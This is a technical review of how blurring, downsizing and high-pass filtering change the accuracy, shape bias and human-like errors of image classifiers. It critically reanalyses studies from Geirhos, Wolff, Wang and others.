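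In their 2018 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues blurred the images directly in pixel space, using a Gaussian kernel cut off at four standard deviations, and padded each image with the average grey of the test set. The strongest blur, with a standard deviation of 40 pixels, therefore fades the borders towards grey as well as removing detail. At that level, the padding contributes half the weight for a pixel in the middle of an edge, three quarters for a corner pixel, and about 26% averaged over the whole image. With a standard deviation of 10 pixels, the average is 7%.

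Cutting off the bell curve too early makes the blur weaker than intended. The blur function in torchvision, a widely used image library, takes a kernel width as well as $s$. If a programmer asks for $s = 2.5$ with a kernel only 5 pixels wide, the weights have a standard deviation of only 1.3 pixels, and the amplitude halves at 29 cycles per image instead of 17. The programmer can detect the mistake by filtering a single bright pixel and measuring the spread of the result.

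### Why downsizing is also a filter

A picture 64 pixels wide and 64 high can hold at most 32 cycles along each axis. Shrinking a 224-pixel picture to that size therefore removes all frequencies above 32 cycles, and enlarging it again does not restore them. Shrinking reduces the number of pixel values from 50,176 to 4,096.

How well resizing removes high frequencies depends on the software. Good resizing functions average neighbouring pixels before shrinking the picture, which weakens the high frequencies. Functions that only keep some of the pixels can cause aliasing, in which high frequencies reappear as low ones. On a 64-pixel grid, a wave of 40 cycles has the same values as a wave of 24, so fine stripes turn into coarser stripes that were not in the photograph. Image libraries differ in whether they prevent aliasing by default.

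### People and networks on blurred pictures

People outperformed all three networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested on blurred pictures in 2018, and the margin was larger than for phase noise or power equalisation. The networks' confidence was also an unreliable sign of error, because ResNet-152 became more certain again at the stronger levels of blur.

The paper reports eight blur levels, but its supplement lists only seven widths: 0, 1, 3, 7, 10, 15 and 40 pixels. The list probably leaves one out, because each person completed 1,280 trials with 160 pictures per level (10 per class), which makes eight levels. The public repository has a table of accuracies for every condition, which is a better source for the levels when plotting or reusing the blur curve.

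The gap may reflect the networks' training rather than an inability to use coarse layout. They had learned from mostly sharp photographs, while people see blur whenever something is out of focus. A ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on blurred pictures outperformed people at classifying them. The gap closed slowly for networks without such training. In 2021, the blur dataset was still one of the five benchmark datasets on which no model had outperformed people.

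### Adversarially trained networks on Caltech-256

Some networks classify low-pass pictures far better than others, even without training on them. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on pictures with small changes chosen to make the network misclassify them. All were ResNet-18 networks that started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on Caltech-256, which contains 30,607 photographs in 257 categories. Zhang and Zhu filtered the test pictures with a sharp circular mask and scored each network only on pictures it had classified correctly before filtering.

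| Network | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.8% | 16.5% | 73.5% |
| Standard, undertrained | 14.5% | 17.6% | 62.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 71.1% | 3.6% | 73.4% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so as a control Zhang and Zhu stopped training a standard network early, at 69% accuracy instead of 83%. This network did no better on low-pass pictures than the fully trained one, so lower accuracy alone does not make a network tolerant of blur. The adversarially trained network has no advantage when the mask removes components at random, so it is not simply better at coping with missing components.

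The scoring rule does not cause the difference either. For about 13% of all test pictures, the standard network was correct both before and after low-pass filtering. Zhang and Zhu report accuracies of 66% to 79% on ordinary pictures for networks with this type of adversarial training, so the corresponding figure for adversarial training is between 47% and 56%.

A plausible reason is the size of the changes used in training. In the strongest version, the adversary could alter each pixel by up to 8 grey levels out of 255. Changes of this size can overwrite much of a photograph's faint fine detail but not its broad areas of light and dark, so a network learns to rely only on those broad areas.

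Zhang and Zhu interpret the result as a preference for shape over texture, on the grounds that texture is mostly high-frequency. The experiment shows only that the network can do without high frequencies. They do not give the mask's radius, so we cannot say how many cycles per image the adversarially trained network needed. Because the mask was sharp, the standard network's 15.8% may partly reflect ringing.

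### Imagen and the generative explanation

Blur became central to a larger debate in 2023, when an image generator made the most human-like errors yet on the model-vs-human benchmark. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. With Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to a test image, had the model reconstruct it once per class using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog", and chose the class whose reconstruction was closest to the original. The third model, Parti, builds an image piece by piece and directly gives the image's probability under each prompt.

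All three had a shape bias close to that of people, and Imagen also matched people's accuracy on blurred pictures. Jaini and colleagues suggested that the noise in diffusion training, which hides fine detail, makes a model rely on low frequencies. Across 60 models, accuracy on blurred pictures correlated with shape bias (0.59). The team also trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with diffusion-style noise. When they added the noise at test time too, its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.78. But its accuracy on the benchmark fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18, so the noise reproduced only the shape bias among Imagen's human-like scores.

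Wolff and colleagues noticed a simpler possible explanation for Imagen's human-like errors. The version of Imagen in these tests accepts images of 64 by 64 pixels, so Jaini and colleagues had shrunk every test image to that size, which removes high frequencies. If removing them makes errors more human-like, an ordinary classifier's errors should also become more human-like when its images are first shrunk to that size.

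### Blurring the test pictures

To test this, Wolff and colleagues used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer trained on about two billion captioned pictures from the web. Without retraining the model, they gave it the benchmark's pictures after filtering them, either with a Gaussian blur or by shrinking and then enlarging them. They compared the model's answers with those of people who had seen the unfiltered pictures.

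| Classifier | Input | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | as shown | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | unfiltered | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | blurred by 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
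| Imagen | shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | enlarged to 512 pixels | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Parti | 256 pixels | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

Blurring by 2.5 pixels raised the network's error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, leaving a gap to the human level of 0.43 that is half the size of Imagen's. Shape bias kept rising with stronger blur, while error consistency peaked and then declined. The blur removes more than the resizing does, which probably explains why it changes all three scores more. It already cuts the amplitude to 8% at 32 cycles per image, the highest frequency the small grid can represent.

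Blur lowers the network's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, exactly the human level, which raises the highest error consistency it can reach. But the drop in accuracy does not explain the gain in error consistency by itself. If we treat the benchmark as a single condition and turn some of the network's correct answers into random errors until its accuracy is 0.72, error consistency falls to about 0.24. Blur must therefore make the network fail on pictures that people also find hard.

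Blurring raised shape bias and error consistency for almost all the models that Wolff and colleagues tried, including convolutional networks, and most strongly for OpenCLIP models that divide the image into small patches. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 with a 3-pixel blur, slightly more than the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained with noise. The gains appeared for every distortion in the benchmark. When Wolff and colleagues removed low frequencies instead, accuracy fell sharply and error consistency was low.

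Wolff and colleagues picked 2.5 pixels as the best width using the same pictures and human answers on which they report the score, so 0.37 may be slightly optimistic. The bias is likely to be small because they tuned only one number.

### How far the resizing explains Imagen

The resizing explanation is convincing for error consistency. Of the three generative models, only Imagen stood out, and only Imagen received images shrunk to 64 pixels. Stable Diffusion and Parti agreed with people no more than unfiltered OpenCLIP did, so being generative is not enough to make a model's errors human-like. OpenCLIP did better than Imagen when its images were also shrunk to 64 pixels.

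Shape bias is harder to explain by resizing, which cannot account for the scores of 0.93 for Stable Diffusion and 0.92 for Parti because their images were not shrunk. Both models do compress the image internally, however, which may also discard some detail. Jaini and colleagues warn that the three models differ in size, training data, input resolution and language encoder, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause.

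Wolff and colleagues show that low-pass filtering is sufficient to make a classifier's errors this human-like. Testing Imagen at a higher resolution, which they do not do, would show how much of its score depends on the small input. If blurring the pictures for Stable Diffusion raised its error consistency as it did OpenCLIP's, that would be further evidence that low-pass filtering makes errors more human-like.

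### The learned filter

Wolff and colleagues also searched for the best filter without deciding its shape in advance. They gave the filter 12,544 adjustable values, one for each frequency in a quarter of the Fourier plane, and left the network's weights fixed. For each picture, they worked out whether a classifier with the highest possible error consistency would be right or wrong. They then adjusted the filter so that the network gave the correct answer for pictures this classifier would get right and its most likely wrong answer for the others.

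The resulting filter passes mainly low frequencies, and the pictures it produces look just like those with a 2.5-pixel blur. Its error consistency of 0.38 is the highest in the table, but Wolff and colleagues trained the filter on the same pictures they used to compute this score. They had fewer than 12,000 pictures, so they held none out for testing.

They take the outcome as evidence that low-pass filters are likely optimal. The training procedure weakens this argument because it penalised large filter values to prevent overfitting. Such a penalty first shrinks the values that least affect the network's answers, and high frequencies have little power in photographs. The penalty could therefore have pushed the filter towards a low-pass shape even if high frequencies did no harm. A run that penalised departures from 1 instead of from 0 would distinguish between the two explanations.

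### The match to human contrast sensitivity

Wolff and colleagues propose that blur works because human vision filters pictures in a similar way. The eye's optics blur the image on the retina, and the early stages of processing respond more strongly to some frequencies than to others. The contrast sensitivity function summarises these effects by giving, for each frequency, the inverse of the lowest contrast at which people can see a grating. With unlimited viewing time, the function peaks at around 3 cycles per degree and falls on both sides. For brief presentations, the peak moves towards lower frequencies and the function looks more like a low-pass filter.

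They adapted a published model of this function to a picture that appears abruptly and vanishes after 200 milliseconds, then found the Gaussian most similar to the result. Its width was about 2.5 pixels, the same as that of the blur with the highest error consistency. On the laboratory screen, this blur halves the amplitude at about 6.4 cycles per degree.

The agreement is less precise than it sounds. The comparison weights the mismatch at each frequency by roughly $1/f^2$ to reflect the power spectrum of photographs. This puts two thirds of the weight below 1 cycle per degree, where a 2.5-pixel blur leaves 98% of the amplitude, so the fit depends comparatively little on the frequencies the blur removes. However, Wolff and colleagues report that the best width barely changes with other exponents.

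A more direct test used the human contrast sensitivity function itself as the filter. This gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best Gaussian filter. Shrinking the pictures to 64 pixels, which is not based on human vision, gave 0.35, so the human curve does not clearly perform better on this benchmark than other low-pass filters.

Multiplying a photograph's amplitudes by the contrast sensitivity curve may remove more detail than human vision does, because the curve describes the faintest patterns people can see and most test photographs have contrast well above that threshold. At higher contrasts, the apparent strength of a pattern depends much less on its frequency.

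### Limits that the study states

Wolff and colleagues did not test whether blur also makes a network's internal activity more like the brain's. Brain-Score, the usual platform for such comparisons, presents pictures to every model at a standard visual size and pads them with grey to fit. The padding shrinks the picture itself, which adds another low-pass filter and would interfere with the one under test.

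They also cannot say whether the best filter would change if people looked for longer. Their explanation predicts that it should, because the sensitivity curve changes shape with viewing time. But people who look for longer make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those come from lapses of attention or slips of the hand, which leaves little for error consistency to measure. Beyond 200 milliseconds, people also start to move their eyes across the picture.

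### Whose shape bias is it?

Low-pass filtering the input raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96 without changing its weights. Each score therefore describes the weights together with the input filter. Similarly, Imagen's shape bias of 0.99 describes the model with a 64-pixel input.

No input is free of filtering. Even for the "unfiltered" score, a camera lens had blurred the photographs and someone had then reduced them to 224 pixels, so the score on further blurred copies is no more an artefact than that one. The score at 224 pixels is special only because the network learned from pictures of that size, which makes it the natural measure of how the network behaves in ordinary use.

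Differences between networks under the same low-pass filter still reflect what they have learned. Blur removes some cues, so a network must already have learned to use the ones that remain. OpenCLIP could stay at 72% accuracy only because it had already learned to recognise objects from coarse structure. On Caltech-256, the standard networks lost most of their accuracy under a low-pass filter, while the adversarially trained network kept most of its accuracy.

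Shape bias scores on blurred images need careful interpretation, because blur weakens the texture in the image as well as the network's use of it. Even a network that relies strongly on texture will give more shape answers once the texture is gone. The score on blurred images therefore measures how well the network can use shape, while unblurred images are needed to measure which cue it uses when both are available.

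A ranking of models by shape bias or error consistency can therefore reverse if one receives smaller images than the others. Comparisons are fairest when researchers test every model at the same series of blur widths, state the widths in cycles per image, and report accuracy alongside the other scores. The human eye also filters out fine detail, so human scores can depend on viewing distance. If people sat at half the distance from the screen, each pattern would cover twice the visual angle, and they could see finer detail in the same photograph.

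## High-pass filtering

A high-pass filter keeps what a blur removes, so the usual procedure begins with a blur. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues blurred each greyscale picture with a Gaussian, subtracted the blurred copy from the original, and added a constant to bring the mean back to 0.4423, the average grey of the test pictures. They then clipped values to the range 0 to 1.

The subtraction leaves every phase alone. If a blur of $s$ pixels multiplies the amplitude at frequency $f$ by $H(f)$, what remains after the subtraction is

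$$1 - H(f) = 1 - e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 f^2}$$

A wider blur removes more from the copy and so leaves more in the high-pass picture, which means that smaller values of $s$ give stronger filtering. The experiment used eight levels: the unfiltered picture and widths of 3, 1.5, 1, 0.7, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4 pixels.

### How much contrast survives

At the narrow end of that range the formula stops working, because the bell curve is narrower than the pixels that have to represent it. For $s = 0.4$ the software samples the curve at whole pixels and gets weights of about 0.04, 0.92 and 0.04 along each axis. The blurred copy is then nearly identical to the original. Along a row, the subtraction leaves

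$$x - (0.04\,l + 0.92\,x + 0.04\,r) = 0.08\left(x - \frac{l+r}{2}\right)$$

where $l$ and $r$ are the left and right neighbours of the pixel $x$. This is 8% of the difference between a pixel and the average of its neighbours. In a 224-pixel picture it keeps about 16% of the amplitude at 112 cycles per image, the highest horizontal frequency, and 0.3% at 10 cycles. The usual conversion from blur width to frequency would put the half-amplitude point at 105 cycles, but no horizontal frequency keeps half its amplitude.

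The table gives the same calculation for other widths. The last column is an estimate for a picture with a $1/f$ amplitude spectrum.

| Blur $s$ (pixels) | Amplitude left at 10 cycles per image | At 112 cycles per image | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 100% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 100% | 49% |
| 1 | 4% | 99% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 82% | 30% |
| 0.55 | 1% | 55% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 0.3% | 16% | 7% |

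The strongest filter reduces the standard deviation of a photograph's grey values from, for example, 0.2 to about 0.014, which is three or four grey levels out of 256. Geirhos and colleagues note that the pictures approach a uniform grey. Because the contrast is so low, almost no pixels needed clipping.

As the filter setting falls from 0.7 to 0.4 pixels, contrast drops by a factor of more than four, but the balance of frequencies hardly changes. The amplitude left at 10 cycles stays at about 2% of the amplitude left at 112 cycles. Half of the experiment's eight levels lie in this range. A drop in accuracy there mostly reflects how well an observer copes with fainter copies of the same edges, although the axis is labelled as a filter setting.

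Saving the filtered picture can remove more detail, because the program rounds to whole grey levels. A pattern that varied by three grey levels from pixel to pixel in the photograph varies by about half a level after the strongest filter, so rounding can erase it. Where the border of the photograph differs from the grey padding around it, the subtraction also leaves a faint line along the edge of the picture.

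*Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies*, a brain-imaging study, warns against ever high-pass filtering an image by subtracting a blurred copy, on the grounds that this causes ringing and spurious negative values. I don't think this holds for a Gaussian blur. Subtracting a Gaussian-blurred copy is the same as multiplying the spectrum by $1-H$, where $H$ is the blur's transfer function, and this curve is smooth, so it should not cause ringing. Negative values appear whenever an image's mean brightness is removed, whatever the method.

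The better objection to the Gaussian filter is that it leaks low frequencies, as Perfetto and colleagues suspected. At a quarter of the cutoff frequency, it keeps 4% of the amplitude, compared with 0.4% for a second-order Butterworth filter. The 4% matters because the amplitude in a photograph is four times higher at a quarter of the cutoff than at the cutoff, so after filtering, the leaked component is about a third as strong as the one at the cutoff.

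### Leaving the contrast low or rescaling it

High-pass scenes were also faint in *Age-Related Differences in Spatial Frequency Processing during Scene Categorization*, with a contrast (standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for low-pass scenes. When the experimenters set both to 0.1, the share of trials without a response fell from 9.7% to 1.9%. Older participants still did worse than younger ones on the high-pass scenes, so contrast alone did not cause that difference.

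Perfetto and colleagues measured the effect of contrast directly. Twenty-one people did their six-category scene task, in which chance is 16.7%.

| Scenes | Contrast left as filtered | Contrast equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies only | 48.6% | 52.3% |
| High frequencies only | 17.3% | 53.9% |

Fine detail is as useful as coarse layout for recognising a scene when contrast is rescaled, but without rescaling an experimenter would conclude that it is useless. To equalise the contrast, Perfetto and colleagues subtracted each picture's mean and divided by its standard deviation. They then clipped values more than two standard deviations from the mean (about 4% of pixels) and divided by the standard deviation again, because clipping had reduced it slightly. Finally, they stretched the filtered and unfiltered versions of a scene together to the displayable range.

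Contrast mattered less in *Spatial frequency preferences of representations of indoor and natural scene categories*, where people categorised 95.8% of high-pass scenes correctly at natural contrast and 92.5% at equalised contrast. But accuracy was above 90% in every condition of that experiment, which left little room for a difference to appear.

The two versions test different things about a classifier. A picture left faint keeps the fine detail at its original strength, or weaker where the filter is gradual. If a network recognises the picture, it can use detail of that strength without any coarse layout. If the network fails, the detail may be uninformative to it, or the whole picture may be too faint. Networks usually standardise their input with fixed constants from the training set, so a faint picture remains faint after this step.

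Rescaling removes the second explanation for a failure. Unlike spectral flattening, it multiplies all frequencies by the same factor, so their relative strengths stay the same. A network that fails on the rescaled picture probably cannot recognise the object from fine detail. Success shows less about how the network handles ordinary photographs. After the strongest filter in the 2018 experiment, the factor would be around 15, and ordinary photographs never contain fine detail that strong. Rescaling also amplifies sensor noise and compression errors, as well as rounding errors if the program has already saved the filtered picture with 256 grey levels.

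A useful third condition is the unfiltered photographs with their contrast reduced to match the faint high-pass versions. If accuracy falls as far on these as on the high-pass images, the drop under high-pass filtering is mostly due to reduced contrast.

### People and networks on faint high-pass pictures

Geirhos and colleagues left the contrast of their high-pass pictures low, and people beat all three ImageNet networks by a large margin. In a separate experiment, the researchers reduced the contrast of unfiltered pictures to as little as 1% of full contrast, and people led by only a small margin. Low contrast is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap on high-pass pictures, although nobody matched the contrast levels of the two experiments, and a faint outline may be harder for a network than a faint photograph.

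Later evidence suggests that contrast is part of the problem. In 2021, SimCLR networks did unusually well on three distortions (pixel noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering), all of which produce low-contrast pictures. Even the noise test reduces the contrast to 30% before adding noise. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained with labels did equally well if their training included SimCLR's random alterations of the pictures, some of which vary the contrast as well as the colour. Training on varied contrast may therefore have helped, though the blurs and crops among those alterations could also have contributed.

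The best models had overtaken people on this test by 2021, but people may have been at a disadvantage at the finest scale, 112 cycles per image. On the laboratory screen, that is about 37 cycles per degree, and people can see patterns that fine only at high contrast.

### Do networks use detail that people cannot see?

The best-known argument that they do comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, with a sharp circular mask. Components within a radius $r$ of zero frequency go into the low part, and the rest go into the high part. The two parts add up to the original picture.

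Wang and colleagues show eight test pictures, each split at a radius of 12 into low- and high-frequency parts. A ResNet-18 classified the originals correctly, and also the high parts, which look to a person like almost nothing. It misclassified the low parts, which look almost the same as the originals, so its answers for these pictures followed the high parts. Wang and colleagues selected the eight because they behave this way, so the pictures show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The sharp mask also adds ripples to the low part with a period of about 2.7 pixels, and the network may have responded to those.

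For their wider argument, Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image, while the network detects both the low- and high-frequency parts. If so, a network trained to match human labels may learn to use high-frequency patterns that no person could check. These patterns may hold equally well for new pictures, so they need not be accidents of the training set.

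The assumption depends on how large the picture appears. If a CIFAR-10 picture covers 3 degrees of the visual field, as in the laboratory experiments above, 12 cycles per image is 4 cycles per degree, close to where human contrast sensitivity peaks. The eye can resolve such patterns at that size, so people would miss them because the patterns are faint or because the picture is printed much smaller. Wang and colleagues based the assumption on how the pictures look and did not measure what observers could see.

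From this assumption they derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If a network answers differently for a picture and its low-frequency part, while a person sees no difference, the network cannot both classify the picture correctly and keep its answer under every change of that size. The logic is sound, but the change is not small. For a 32-pixel picture with a $1/f$ spectrum and a standard deviation of 0.2, removing all frequencies above radius 12 changes the pixels by about 18 grey levels (root mean square). Adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to 8 levels per pixel, so we can conclude little about them from this argument alone.

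### Training on one part and testing on the whole

Wang and colleagues also trained new networks on only the low or only the high frequencies, rescaled to the normal pixel range, and tested them on ordinary pictures. Chance accuracy is 10%. The second column is an estimate for a $1/f$ spectrum.

| Radius | Contrast power above the radius | Trained on low part | Trained on high part |
|---|---|---|---|
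| 4 | 45% | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 24% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 12% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 3% | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All of these networks classified at least 94% of their own training pictures correctly, so the ones trained on high-frequency parts did learn something. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between low frequencies and labels generalises much better than the link between high frequencies and labels, which would explain why networks learn it first in ordinary training.

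The comparison is uneven, though. At radius 12, 12% of the contrast power in the test pictures is new to a network trained on low-frequency parts, compared with 88% for a network trained on high-frequency parts. For the second network, the familiar detail is also only about a third as strong, relative to the picture's contrast, as in training. That network might fail even if it had learned patterns that hold for every picture in CIFAR-10. Testing it on the high-frequency parts of new pictures would show whether it had.

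Another of their experiments supports the conclusion better. They trained one network on the correct labels and another on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising individual pictures. After one pass through the data, the network with correct labels classified about 40% of training pictures correctly from the part within radius 4. The network with shuffled labels learned almost nothing from that part and needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy. An ordinary network evidently learns coarse structure first and finer detail later.

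Some training methods increase a network's use of fine detail. In training curves from Wang and colleagues, a network classified the high-frequency parts of images better when trained with Mix-up, which blends pairs of images and their labels, or with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network. They suggest that rescaling helps because high-frequency signals are weak and a network would otherwise be slow to pick them up. Consistent with this, batch normalisation helped less when they trained on only the low-frequency parts, and least at radius 4.

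They also tried to make a trained network less sensitive to fine detail by smoothing the filters in its first layer. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy under a standard adversarial attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%. Adversarial training achieved 70.7% on ordinary pictures and 40.3% under the same attack. Smoothing the filters without retraining also disrupts the later layers that depend on them, so the lost accuracy doesn't measure how much the network used high frequencies.

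To test whether the high-frequency part is only noise, Wang and colleagues instead split pictures with a matrix decomposition common in noise removal. They found far fewer pictures for which the minor part determined the network's answer. They take this as a sign that the network uses more than random noise in the high frequencies. This seems reasonable, though it again rests on searching for examples.

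The preference for high frequencies did not hold in their one test on large photographs. An object detector scored 35.6% on the standard precision measure for the COCO dataset with intact images, 27.5% with only the frequencies within radius 128, and 10.7% with only those outside it. In 1,684 of the 5,000 images, it detected some objects better from the low frequencies than from the original image, for no reason a person could see.

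### Radius 12 in a small and a large picture

The radius is measured in cycles across the whole picture, so where a given radius falls in the frequency range depends on the picture's size in pixels. A radius of 12 is three quarters of the highest frequency along an axis in a 32-pixel picture (16 cycles), but only about a tenth of the highest in a 224-pixel picture (112 cycles). The last column is again based on an assumed $1/f$ spectrum.

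| Picture width | Radius | Stripe period at the radius | Components in the high part | Contrast power in the high part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 12 | 2.7 pixels | 57% | 12% |
| 224 pixels | 12 | 19 pixels | 99% | 45% |
| 224 pixels | 84 | 2.7 pixels | 56% | 8% |

At radius 12, the high-frequency part of a large photograph contains everything finer than stripes 19 pixels wide, including clear outlines, and most people would recognise it easily. Removing the same share of the available frequencies as Wang and colleagues did would require a radius of 84.

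Which match is better depends on the purpose. If the object fills the picture in both cases, 12 cycles per image describes the same level of detail on the object, equivalent to about 12 stripes across a frog. The high-frequency part of a CIFAR-10 picture runs from 12 to about 23 cycles per image, which would count as fairly coarse structure in a 224-pixel photograph. Matching the share of the frequency range instead keeps the filter in the same place relative to the pixel grid, and so relative to the small filters in a network's first layer. Papers should therefore report the picture size as well as the filter radius.

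### High-pass pictures from ImageNet

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. They removed a square block around zero frequency from each image's spectrum. The block covered 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the range along each axis, which put the cutoffs at about 11 to 44 cycles per image. For each network, they averaged the accuracy over the four cutoffs and divided it by the accuracy on intact images.

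Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised an average of only 9% of the high-pass pictures. The highest reported ratio of high-pass to intact accuracy was 0.13, for a network trained with a method called PRIME. That network recognised 76.9% of intact pictures, so its ratio implies about 10% on high-pass pictures, which roughly agrees with the 9% figure. PRIME includes randomly filtered pictures in training, which makes its lead less surprising. The standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of 0.01 for high-pass pictures and 0.63 for low-pass pictures at the same four cutoffs.

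With 1,000 classes, chance is 0.1%, so 9% is still far above chance. The better networks correctly classified some pictures that people would probably get wrong, and Gavrikov and Keuper show examples that look almost blank until the contrast is rescaled. This is the effect that Wang and colleagues described, on large photographs, but it accounts for a small minority of pictures even in the network that shows it most. The 9% is an average across cutoffs, and accuracy is presumably well above it at the mildest cutoff and well below it at the strictest.

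Their procedure may make the networks look slightly worse than they are. The block includes zero frequency, and the published formula does not restore the mean grey. If the filter comes before the network's usual standardisation, the network receives pictures that are much darker than any photograph as well as low in contrast. (The block is also one row and one column off centre, so some components lose their partner and end up at half strength, but this affects very few of them.)

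Adversarial training removes the small ability that standard networks have to classify high-pass filtered images. All but the most weakly trained of the adversarial networks in this collection had a ratio of 0.00, in line with the 3.6% that Zhang and Zhu measured on Caltech-256.

Architecture also affects accuracy on high-frequency content. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found that the vision transformer ViT-B was more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures (82.0% against 79.8%) but less accurate on their high-frequency components. The paper suggests that stacked attention layers act like repeated low-pass filters, while convolutions respond more to fine detail. Transformers that include convolution-like steps or work at several scales did better than ViT-B on high frequencies and about equally well on low ones.

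### Networks that have trained on filtered pictures

Poor accuracy on high-pass pictures could mean that the pictures contain too little information, or that the network never learned to use that information alone. Yedla and Dubey (2020), in *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks*, separate the two explanations by comparing networks trained with and without filtered pictures. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a ResNet-101 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For a second version of each network, they doubled the training set by adding a filtered copy of every picture, choosing a high-pass or low-pass filter at random. The table shows results for their widest kernel, 7 pixels.

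| Test set and training | Ordinary pictures | High-pass, $s = 0.5$ | High-pass, $s = 1.5$ | Low-pass, $s = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.0% | 17.9% | 22.0% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10, filtered copies added | 93.9% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 82.9% |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary training | 71.4% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 25.5% |
| TinyImageNet, filtered copies added | 70.0% | 21.3% | 28.8% | 49.7% |

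The networks with ordinary training recognise few high-pass pictures, though more than the 10% and 0.5% expected from guessing. Their low accuracy on CIFAR-10, the dataset Wang and colleagues used, makes it unlikely that those researchers' eight pictures are typical. With filtered copies in training, accuracy on high-pass pictures rises several-fold, while accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by about one percentage point. High-pass pictures therefore retain much of the information needed for recognition, but ordinary training did not require the networks to learn to classify without the rest of the picture.

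One can infer less about particular frequencies from these numbers. Yedla and Dubey give the width and standard deviation of each kernel but no formula for the high-pass filter, and their results don't fit a filter that subtracts a blurred copy of the image. Such a filter leaves more of the picture when the kernel is wider, so accuracy should rise with kernel width. On CIFAR-10 with $s = 1.5$, it falls from 93.6% at a width of 2 pixels to 22.0% at 7. Their filter may therefore sharpen edges while leaving some of the coarse picture in place, at least for small kernels, and one cannot convert its settings to cycles per image.

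The 63.3% score listed for the network trained on filtered copies, with a kernel width of 7 pixels, also looks like an error. With $s = 0.5$, kernels of 5, 6 and 7 pixels are practically identical, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 17.9% with all three. The network trained on filtered copies scores 77.1% at widths of 5 and 6, so its true score at 7 is probably about 77%.

The training filters came from the same family as the test filters, so the gain does not show that the networks would cope with a different high-pass filter. As with blur and phase noise, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on high-pass pictures, and it beat people on them by a wide margin. People therefore outperformed the standard networks because they could handle such pictures without having trained on them.

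## Follow-up tests: retraining, noise in one band and removing single frequencies

When a classifier's accuracy falls on scrambled, equalised or filtered pictures, the pictures may no longer contain the information it needs, or they may still contain enough but look too unlike the training pictures. For all four manipulations, the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right. One way to choose between them is to train a new classifier on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy. Two other tests change only part of the spectrum, by adding noise to one band or removing a single frequency.

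### Training on one distortion

The ResNet-50 networks that beat people on phase noise, blur and high-pass filtering were part of a larger 2018 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each of several distortions. They trained the networks directly on the 16 everyday classes, using about a fifth of ImageNet, and applied the distortion to each training picture at a random strength. The other networks also beat people on the distortion they were trained on, wherever human results were available.

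A retrained network's accuracy is a lower bound on the information in the altered pictures. Yedla and Dubey used this to show that high-pass pictures retain much of what recognition needs. Low accuracy after retraining is harder to interpret, because the training may have been too short. For example, networks trained on flattened pictures start learning late.

The specialists did not become more robust in general. Training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on a few others and reduced it on others. The clearest failure involved uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either was close to chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight kinds of picture at once, leaving out one of the two noises. These networks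 did well on all the kinds they were trained on but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, where a specialist scores above 70% and chance is about 6%.

Retraining can show that filtered images still contain enough information to classify them, but it shows much less about why the original network failed, because the new network may recognise dogs in blurred images using features that the original never uses on sharp ones.

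### Severely filtered ImageNet

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on extremely filtered ImageNet pictures, using the same filter in training and testing. Chance accuracy is 0.1%, but the networks still scored above 30% on low-pass pictures that look like simple blobs of colour, and about 50% on high-pass pictures so faint that people see almost nothing.

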